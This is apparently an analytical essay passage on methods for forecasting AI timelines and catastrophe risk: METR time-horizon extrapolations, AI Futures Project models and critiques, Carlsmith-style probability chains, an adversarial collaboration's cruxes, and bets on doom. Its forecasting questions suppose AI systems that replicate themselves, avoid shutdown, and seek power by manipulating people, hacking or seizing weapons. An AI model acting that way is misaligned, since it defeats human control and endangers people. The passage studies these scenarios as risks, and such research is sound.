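The time horizon METR measures has doubled about every seven months over the long run, but closer to every four months since 2024. Seven doublings would take 28 months at the faster rate, ending in mid-2028, and 49 months at the slower rate, ending in spring 2030. The table also covers a required task three times as long and a required success rate of 80% instead of 50%. At 80%, Mythos had a horizon of only 3.1 hours.

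| From | To | Doublings | 4 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | 2,000 hours | 7.0 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| 16 hours (50% success) | 6,000 hours | 8.6 | January 2029 | March 2031 |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | 2,000 hours | 9.3 | April 2029 | August 2031 |

Tripling the task length adds about 6 or 11 months, depending on the doubling rate. That is less than the 21-month gap between the dates the two rates give for the original task. This is reassuring, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. The starting point is also uncertain. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the whole extrapolation is in a range METR cannot yet check. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project worried in December 2025 that METR would have practically given up measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost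 so much more to build and to test on people.

The project's full model adjusts the straight line in three ways. Growth in computing power and research staff may slow down, which would delay the automated coder. AI may speed up AI research, which would bring it forward. Even without that speedup, each doubling of the time horizon may take less time than the last. If AI will one day outperform people on tasks of every length, its time horizon must eventually become infinite, which can't happen with steady exponential growth. The group runs the model many times with different inputs to get a range of dates.

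### A curve that reaches infinity

An earlier version of the model accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025. That summer titotal, a computational physicist, reviewed its method and roughly 300 lines of code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One part of the model extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon, starting from 15 minutes. The forecasters gave about a 40% chance that each doubling of the horizon would take 4.5 months, and another 40% that each would take 10% less time than the one before.

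titotal objected most to the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and so on, then even an infinite number of doublings takes only

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user started the simulation with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most common arrival date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

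The 10% therefore mattered a lot, but the forecasters had entered it as a fixed number, with no uncertainty and little explanation. The next table shows how long the curve takes to reach the horizons that the two main forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work and Eli Lifland chose 10 years. The calculation uses a 2,000-hour working year and leaves out any effect of AI on the speed of research.

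| Each doubling takes | 1.5 months of work | 10 years of work | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| As long as the last | 45 months | 73 months | Never |
| 5% less time than the last | 36 months | 51 months | 90 months |
| 10% less time than the last | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |

The two forecasters disagreed about the necessary horizon by a factor of 80. That puts their dates 28 months apart on the steady trend, but only 8 months apart on the 10% curve. A reader who saw only the final dates could easily have mistaken their closeness for strong evidence, when it came largely from the choice of curve.

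titotal accepted that a curve with an infinity in it might be a fair approximation over a few years, but wanted evidence for this particular one. The forecasters had argued that AI companies used to wait longer before releasing their models, so the trend in public releases hid an acceleration. titotal showed that if the delays had shrunk, the true trend would be slower than it looked, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. The claim that AI must eventually manage tasks of any length is better, but it supports every curve that gets there, including those that take 50 years.

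Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared, and released a version of the model that allowed for uncertainty about the 10%. He disagreed with the overall verdict, replying that the model was still the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it explained where the group's dates came from and gave others something to improve. titotal thinks a model needs strong theoretical support or a good fit to existing data before anyone bases decisions on it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the challenge but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a fit to past data.

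A decision maker who needs a date has to use something, and her guess will rest on assumptions whether or not she builds a model. But even the least bad model may be too weak to improve on a simple trend, and the accelerating curve was not supported well enough to justify its influence on the result. *The practical value of flawed models*, an essay that praises titotal's work, says its author had already found the curve suspicious and set its probability to about zero, which he could do because the code was public.

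### Which revisions came from data

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times since. In December 2025 it released a new model with later dates. With Lifland's best guesses as inputs, the forecast for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the accelerating version of the old model to December 2031 in the new one. The group listed the reasons for the difference.

| Change to the model | Delay |
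|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly about how time horizons grow | about 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it can fully automate coding | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | about 1 year |

Only 0.6 of the five years clearly came from new measurements, which showed that the 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than expected. Much of the rest came from correcting mistakes. The old model didn't account for research getting harder as the easier discoveries run out, and a bug made it overestimate how much AI would help before it could replace human coders.

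The forecasters' own views changed less than the model's forecast. They adjust its output for whatever it leaves out, and in April 2025 Lifland had already put the superhuman coder in 2030, later than the model did. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), between April 2025 and January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. Several newspapers exaggerated the delay by comparing 2027, the year the group had thought most likely, with the date the new model gave for Lifland's best guesses. They also presented that date as Kokotajlo's view. In a lopsided forecast, the most likely year can come well before a date calculated from best guesses, so part of the reported delay came only from comparing different statistics.

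The next revision, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time most of the stated reasons were based on data. METR had improved its test, new models had kept up the fast trend, and both men cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5.

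Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this change brings his forecast forward by about six months, roughly a third of his revision. The effect would be smaller on an accelerating curve. The group mentions no such change for Lifland, whose forecast moved about as far, so the data were probably enough to justify most of the shift.

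Kokotajlo deserves some credit because he said in December what would change his mind. He expected progress to slow down within a year or two, and wrote that he would move his dates earlier if benchmark trends continued at the same pace or if AI companies' revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. But he also wrote that he expected to move his next forecast earlier because of private information he already had. Under the martingale rule, he should have made that part of the revision immediately.

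He had also reported that the choice of curve still affected the December model's forecast. With a steady exponential trend and his other inputs unchanged, the model gave 2034 for the automated coder instead of 2029, a larger difference than any of his revisions since *AI 2027*.

### Coding speed and revenue

This dependence on the curve was one reason why the AI Futures Project introduced two more ways to forecast the automated coder in August 2026. The first uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The wait is then

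5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. The forecasters find it easier to say what uplift an automated coder would provide than what time horizon it would need, and the answer depends less on that guess. Using the full model's figure of 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months.

The present uplift matters much more, and nobody has measured it well. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who valued AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, who have reasons to exaggerate, put it at about 4 in an April 2026 survey. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also describes how many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, which makes the time each task takes a less reliable measure of how much they get done.

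| Uplift now | Doubling time | Automated coder (uplift of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic's staff) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 (top of METR's range) | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 (bottom of METR's range) | 5 months | April 2030 |

The second new method extrapolates revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold with every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

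Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three and the methods share assumptions about future computing power. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though Lifland had already seen the output of the simple uplift calculation. They accept that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

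Overall, the August dates were slightly earlier than April's. The group also clarified what it was forecasting. Its documentation had implied that the dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, but some forecasters had been assuming no such slowdown. From August, all the forecasts assumed that development would go as fast as technically possible. Such a change can move a date even if nobody has learned anything new about AI, so the August figures are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

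### Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

Some estimates of P(doom) also come from a published calculation. The best known is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who in 2021 divided the path to catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying these probabilities gave about a 5% chance that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Ten reviewers then gave their own probabilities for the same steps, so readers could see where the reviewers disagreed with him as well as by how much.

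Carlsmith's estimate has a defined event, a deadline and inputs that anyone can dispute. Nobody can test it against new data, because no AI catastrophe has happened. He later raised his figure to about 10%, apparently without publishing which steps had changed. The probability of one step might have doubled, or all six might have risen by about 12% each, and a critic would want to challenge different probabilities in each case.

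*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist, adapted Carlsmith's steps for a survey of 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Fourteen of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey assumed that somebody invents AGI, set no deadline for a catastrophe, and left out catastrophes that people deliberately cause with AI.

| Step, assuming those above it | Everyone | Self-described experts |
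|---|---|---|
| People have strong reasons to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI that still looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It gets an opportunity to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly everyone permanently | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
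| **All six multiplied** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Catastrophe, asked directly** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

The table makes the disagreement easier to locate. If the whole group had given the experts' 75.9% for permanent disempowerment and kept its other answers, its product would have been 24.9%, more than halfway to the experts' 29.6%. Studying whether people could contain a dangerous AI would therefore do more to settle the dispute than studying the incentives to build AGI, on which nearly everyone agrees.

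### Do long chains force low answers?

Critics of this method say that anyone can get a small probability by adding steps. In 2023 two forecasters put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%, after multiplying about ten probabilities that ranged from 16% to 95%. Ten probabilities of 58% multiply to about the same result. One critic compared the calculation to putting the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average at 1/2⁵, or 3%, on the assumption that each quantity has to be above its own average. The real chance is 50%, since a high value for one quantity can make up for a low value for another. In the same way, unusually efficient algorithms could make up for expensive computers.

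The two forecasters replied that they had allowed for such connections, because each of their probabilities already assumed success at the earlier steps. That answer works if every conditional probability is right, since the product is then right however many steps there are. But it is hard to imagine a world in which seven difficult things have already happened and then judge the eighth. Forecasters who won't go above 90% for any single step also can't get above 35% for ten steps together.

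A chain can also miss other routes to the same outcome. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* points out that Carlsmith's steps treat AGI as a single event, but containing the first AGI would not end the danger. If three AGIs each had an independent 18.7% chance of causing catastrophe, the total risk would be 46%. The true figure would be lower because real systems would have much in common.

The method can also favour pessimists. Someone could list six things that must all go right for humanity to survive AGI, give each a 90% chance, and get a P(doom) of 47%. If a forecaster builds one chain for catastrophe and another for survival and gets very different answers, her probabilities are incoherent, so at least some of them are wrong.

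In the survey, multiplying the probabilities of the steps gave an estimate about a fifth lower than asking for the overall probability directly, and about a quarter lower among the experts. This might be the effect the critics describe, or it might come from averaging each step separately before multiplying. If one person gives 90% to both steps of a two-step chain and another gives 10% to both, their products are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging each step first gives 50% for both, and multiplying those averages gives 25%. Either way, people who were already worried did not end up with a low estimate just because there were six steps to multiply.

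### The same survey gives 18.7% or 1.6%

The essay's main claim is that the risk of catastrophe is about 1.6%, far below what its respondents believed. The method comes from a 2018 paper on why nobody has detected alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another's for the second, and so on, then multiplies them. After 5,000 repetitions, slightly more than half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. One very low answer makes the whole product tiny, and a very high answer elsewhere cannot make up for it.

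This is correct, but the average product hardly changes. When the computer picks the answer for each step independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, which is 18.7% again. The 1.6% comes from the same simulations, but it is the geometric mean of the odds, which is much more sensitive to very small values.

The mean is the right summary for the chance of a single event, as it was for the forecaster who thought the risk was probably one in a million but might be 10%. If she thought 0.1% and 30% were equally likely, her probability would be 15%. The geometric mean of the odds would give her 2%, and if she sold bets on the event at that price, she would expect to lose a lot of money on average.

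In the case of aliens, the average is misleading because the average number of civilisations can be high even when there is a large chance that there are none. If a coin flip decided whether the galaxy would have 10 billion civilisations or none, the average would be 5 billion, but there would still be a 50% chance of none. With AI risk, the quantity being averaged is already the chance of catastrophe, so the same objection does not apply.

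The essay has a better argument about how to spend money. If the risk is probably either very low or very high, a plan designed for a 15% risk may suit neither case, and finding out which is true could be very valuable. But the essay's simulated cases combine answers from different people, so many of these cases may describe a set of beliefs that nobody holds. The author acknowledges that the method fails when answers to different steps are correlated, which seems likely when some people are generally more worried than others. Whether to combine people's forecasts by averaging their probabilities or their odds is a separate question.

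The author tested the result under other assumptions. Using only the experts' estimates, or using modified versions of the estimates by Carlsmith and his reviewers, reduced the share of products below 3% from about half to between 35% and 40%. Merging some of the steps barely changed the 1.6%. These are useful checks on the simulation, but they don't test whether 1.6% was the right number to take from it.

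### Openness and accuracy

Because these forecasters published their work, titotal could find the infinite curve, Lifland could correct it, and readers of *'Dissolving' AI Risk* can recover the 18.7% behind its headline. If they had published only a date or a percentage, readers could not have seen the same mistakes. Other things being equal, an estimate that has survived such scrutiny deserves more trust than one nobody could examine.

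But correcting a mistake does not always bring a forecast closer to the truth, because other mistakes may have been cancelling it out. The old AI Futures model, which had a bug and left out diminishing returns, predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The corrected model predicted December 2031. The group has since moved its dates earlier again. If a superhuman coder does arrive in 2027, the old forecast will have been much closer than the corrected one, even though it was badly reasoned.

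Many of the inputs are also guesses, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. Visitors to its website can replace any of them and see how the forecast dates change. Someone who thinks an automated coder needs a time horizon of ten years rather than one can enter that number, but will usually have no more evidence for it than Kokotajlo had for his.

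## Agreeing in advance on what would change minds

In December 2025, Kokotajlo told his readers which benchmark trends and revenue figures would make him forecast earlier dates. People who disagree about AI catastrophe can make similar commitments to each other. They look for cruxes, which are questions that can be answered sooner and whose answers would change someone's view of the larger question. If an event by 2030 would change their minds, they can settle part of their dispute about 2100 by 2030.

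In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues use a hypothetical example to explain what a good crux would do, and report an attempt to find real ones. In the example, Alice puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. But Alice gives this growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once they know whether it has happened, they will agree almost completely.

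### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Because debate in the XPT had not led experts and superforecasters to agree, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller follow-up in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the XPT. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

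The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with a member of the other group, where they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and wrote four more detailed questions that took about an hour each. Participants gave the chance of each event and the chance of catastrophe if that event happened. The organisers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the event did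 not happen.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The 25% and 0.1% that Lohn used to illustrate Belief and Plausibility match the medians from the start of the study, while the study's abstract gives the medians from the end. The ratio between the two groups' medians fell from 250 to about 170, but the debate caused little of this change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

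Adversarial collaborations on other subjects also often end without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers whether their collaborations had shifted anyone's beliefs. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

### What an answer is worth

A question is a poor crux if its answer would not change anyone's mind, or if everyone already knows what the answer will be. The institute accounts for both with a measure called value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects her log score on the larger question to improve once she learns the answer to the nearer one.

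If she gives an event a probability of p, the average log-score penalty she expects is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Write U for the catastrophe and C for the crux. Then

value of information = H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U given C)) − P(not C) × H(P(U given not C))

Suppose she gives catastrophe a 10% chance. She thinks a warning sign is 20% likely, and would raise her estimate to 30% if it appeared. If it doesn't appear, her estimate has to fall to 5%, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The value of the question to her is

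0.3251 − 0.2 × 0.6109 − 0.8 × 0.1985 = 0.0441

An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.3251, the maximum possible. The warning sign is worth 13.6% of that. If she thought the sign only 1% likely to appear, but would still raise her probability of catastrophe to 30% if it did, it would be worth about 0.5% of the maximum.

The institute reports this percentage for each question. For a sample forecaster in the study, the formula gives the published figure of 2.08%. The institute uses base-10 logarithms, which make the scores smaller but leave the percentages unchanged.

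People who think catastrophe is very unlikely must also think they are unlikely to learn anything that would greatly raise their estimate. Under the martingale rule, a sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can give at most a 10% chance that her estimate will rise to 1%.

### The cruxes they found

The table shows some of the most informative questions that resolve by 2030, with each group's median answers. For comparison, the groups' initial estimates of catastrophe were 25% and 0.1%.

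| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Catastrophe if it happens, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers say they have halved their estimates of catastrophe | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster gives AI extinction at least a 5% chance | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
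| Two major powers declare war on each other and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |

The first question was the best at narrowing the disagreement. It resolves "yes" if METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project concludes by the end of 2030 that state-of-the-art models can devise effective strategies for replicating themselves autonomously, acquire resources effectively, and avoid deactivation when operating "in the wild". It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

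The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments about dangerous AI but said a demonstration of dangerous abilities would shift their views. Members of the concerned group disagreed among themselves about what a demonstration would mean. Some thought such abilities would bring the danger closer, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught them in time. This may be why the group's median forecast would remain at 25% after a demonstration.

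The most informative question for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. The question about safety researchers scored 2.43% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and zero for the median sceptic. The question about superforecasters scored 1.15% for the median sceptic and 0.43% for the median concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would take their peers' changes of mind as a sign of new evidence. These questions are unsatisfying cruxes because they do not specify what that evidence would be. Nine of the sceptics also belonged to the group of superforecasters whose median would settle the second question, so they were partly forecasting their own views.

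In both groups, the median member expected that the answers to six questions would not change their mind. These questions included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, and whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before deploying them.

### Why the gap would stay open

Rosenberg and colleagues expected the question about AI's dangerous abilities to close only about 5% of the gap. They illustrate this with a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

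| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Both would be more worried if evaluators found the abilities, but Yael's estimate would rise by far more, so the gap would widen. It would narrow only if they didn't find them. To average the two cases, the researchers combined Blake's and Yael's forecasts into a 22.17% chance of a "yes". This gives an expected gap of

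0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The gap would therefore narrow by one point on average, or 4.6%. The report gives 5.35% because it measures disagreement with log scores instead of percentage points.

Even this narrowing depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about how likely the event is. By the martingale rule, each expects their own estimate of catastrophe to stay the same on average. Using Yael's 31.5% chance of a "yes", the expected gap is still 22.7 points. Using Blake's 15%, it is 20.9 points, because he thinks she overestimates that chance and will probably have to lower her estimate of catastrophe. If they agreed on the chance of a "yes", the average gap could not shrink, however much the answer changed either estimate.

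Alice and Bob had such a good crux because they agreed about what economic growth would mean but disagreed about whether it would happen. The real participants disagreed about both. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, the sceptics gave 2%, and the two groups' ranges did not overlap. If such growth happened, ten participants would become more worried about catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their estimates. Some saw rapid growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, others as a sign that people could control it. For the typical pair, learning whether the growth happened would widen the gap between their estimates of catastrophe.

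The question about safety researchers would widen the expected gap even more. Riley, a concerned participant, put the probability of catastrophe at 30%. She would lower this to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates, and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, put it at 0.0000001% and would not change her estimate either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not halve their estimates, so the expected gap grows from 30 points to about 33.

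### What they still disagreed about

Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main problem. In a final survey, each group's summary of the other side's best arguments largely matched that side's own summary, though some participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them.

Both groups also thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly, and that people would choose not to deploy some systems.

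The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being.

| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40%, not 30%, because medians of separate answers need not sum to the overall median. The two groups were much closer over a thousand years than over the rest of this century. The concerned group expected the danger soon, while the sceptics spread it over many centuries, which makes their disagreement easier to understand but also makes it harder to judge who is right.

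Definitions account for some of the disagreement. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary broadly shared the concerned group's estimates but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. The reader also asked whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people chose to follow advisers that served their interests. But the groups still disagreed widely when the question didn't require extinction. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, while the sceptics gave 1%.

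The two groups reached these forecasts from different starting points. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The concerned group thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, and noted that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species. These starting points resemble the two chains of probabilities that can make a forecaster's P(doom) look small or large. An event in 2030 is unlikely to show which starting point is better.

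### Finding better questions through interviews

Perhaps the participants did not find the best cruxes. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would substantially change that estimate. A typical interview followed a path of increasingly strong warning signs at three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, given the earlier ones. The resulting conditional tree is a diagram of how each event would change the probability of extinction.

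The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with written rules, and eight superforecasters rated how informative they were. The best question resolving by 2030 concerns what the researchers call "administrative disempowerment". It resolves "yes" if AI systems in any country do at least one of the following:

- freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population or 0.5% of GDP for over a year
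- prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months
- limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for at least three months
- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or employment for at least a year

Another question is whether, by 2050, an AI that cost more than $5 million will seek power and its developers will have to try to disable or destroy it for that reason. Power-seeking includes acquiring significant resources, controlling financial accounts, manipulating people, spreading copies of itself, hacking, and seizing control of weapons. A third resolves "yes" if, by 2070, no AGI that performs well on difficult questions and programming also meets tests of alignment, including a survey in which experts judge it to be aligned. An incident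 in the news would settle one of these questions only if someone ruled that it met the written conditions.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). If the two kinds of question were equally informative, a difference at least this large would arise about 2.5% of the time. Among later questions, theirs were eleven times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant.

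This is promising evidence for the interviews, but the platforms had not chosen their questions to predict extinction. The most informative of the popular platform questions scored only 0.28% of the maximum, so it was not hard to beat. The ratings also came from only eight people, all relatively sceptical about AI risk, who often spent a minute or less on a forecast. The 13 questions had passed through a filter, so the ninefold advantage may not apply to all 75.

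Even the best questions were not very informative. The top one, which asks whether AI will cause large-scale deaths and people will fail to respond effectively by 2050, scored 6.34% of the maximum. The question about administrative disempowerment scored 3.55%, so after learning its answer in 2030, the average rater would still expect to keep more than 96% of her uncertainty about extinction.

Experts and superforecasters also preferred different questions, much as the concerned and sceptical groups had. Experts learned most from questions about alignment and concrete harms, while superforecasters cared mainly about the questions on harms.

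### What the answers will grade

Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions will resolve by 2030, which will show which group's nearer-term forecasts were better. This could be more revealing than the XPT, where worried and unworried participants mostly made the same short-term forecasts. If evaluators conclude that AI has the three dangerous abilities, the result will favour the concerned group's median forecast over the sceptics' by a factor of 25. If they don't, it will favour the sceptics' forecast by a factor of 1.3 (0.99/0.75).

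A question can help grade forecasts even if it is not a crux. The concerned group gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI before deployment by 2030, and the sceptics gave 10%. The result will favour the concerned group by a factor of 8 if the government requires testing by then, and the sceptics by a factor of 4.5 if it does not. Yet the median member of each group said that the answer would not change their estimate of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far success on such questions should make people trust a group's forecast for 2100.

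The answers will also let researchers check whether people update as they said they would. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data set lists each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias, so the institute can ask the same people again in 2030 and compare. The comparison will be hard to interpret because the organisers asked about one event at a time. If Yael hears that evaluators found nothing but still says 30% instead of the 19.4% she gave in advance, she may be ignoring the evidence, or something else may have alarmed her.

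Some commitments already looked unreliable during the project. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would barely affect their estimates, but a few then lowered their estimates substantially because policymakers were paying more attention to AI. Answers also changed when people thought for longer. One question was about two separate events by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe if this happened was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the one-hour version. The one-hour figure is lower than the group's estimate without any such disaster, and individual answers to that version ranged from 6% to 90%.

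Most of the dispute would remain even if everyone updated their forecasts exactly as promised. If evaluators found none of the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, and everyone updated on that alone, the concerned group's median forecast would be about 23% and the sceptics' would be 0.1%.

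## Bets and market prices

The participants in the adversarial collaboration lost nothing if they forecast carelessly or later ignored evidence they had promised to take into account. People who lose money when they are wrong have a reason to be more careful. Proper scoring rules create a similar incentive, but only once there is an outcome to score. A bet or a market price can be compared with a forecast immediately, because it shows the terms on which somebody will trade today.

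### Betting on the end of the world

An ordinary bet on extinction is useless to a pessimist, because nobody will be alive to pay her if she wins. *Betting on bad futures* describes a solution that the economist Garett Jones proposed in 2012. The optimist pays the pessimist now, and she pays him back a larger sum if the world survives.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will destroy humanity. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). The world counts as ended only if no biological humans remain on the Earth's surface. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately uses an AGI under their control to end the world in a particular way. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* reports a second bet on the same terms,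 in which Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250 for a promise of $500.

A simpler version shows what probability such a bet implies. A pessimist receives $100 now and repays $200 in ten years if the world is still here. If she puts the chance of doom at p and ignores interest, she breaks even when

(1 − p) × 200 = 100, so p = 50%

But $100 now is worth more than $100 in ten years, because she could invest it. At a real interest rate of r (the rate after inflation), it would grow to 100(1 + r)¹⁰, so the condition becomes

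(1 − p) × 200 = 100(1 + r)¹⁰, so p = 1 − (1 + r)¹⁰/2

| Real interest rate | Break-even probability of doom |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 39% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 7.2% | 0% |

At an interest rate of 7.2%, money doubles in ten years, so the bet is just a loan at the market rate. Caplan's bet lasts 13 years, and money doubles in that time at 5.5%, so he regards it mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

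### Why the implied probability is unreliable

The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how Caplan's bet differed from any other loan. For a pessimist with good credit, the bet is mainly a more expensive loan. If a bank will lend to her at a real rate of 5%, a promise to repay $200 in ten years gets her $123 today from the bank but only $100 from the bet, and she would not have to repay either if the world ended. She should therefore prefer the bank however likely she thinks doom is. Someone who can borrow only at 20% should take the bet even if she thinks doom is impossible.

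The optimist has to worry that the pessimist won't pay. If he could earn 5% elsewhere, he needs to get back an average of $163 if the world survives, so he should refuse the bet if he thinks the chance of default is more than 19%. Another reader suggested that Yudkowsky's credit risk might depend on his beliefs about AI. The optimist's own probability of doom hardly matters, because the end of the world would wipe out his other investments too. Caplan said he would have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he could not collect if it ended, whatever the cause.

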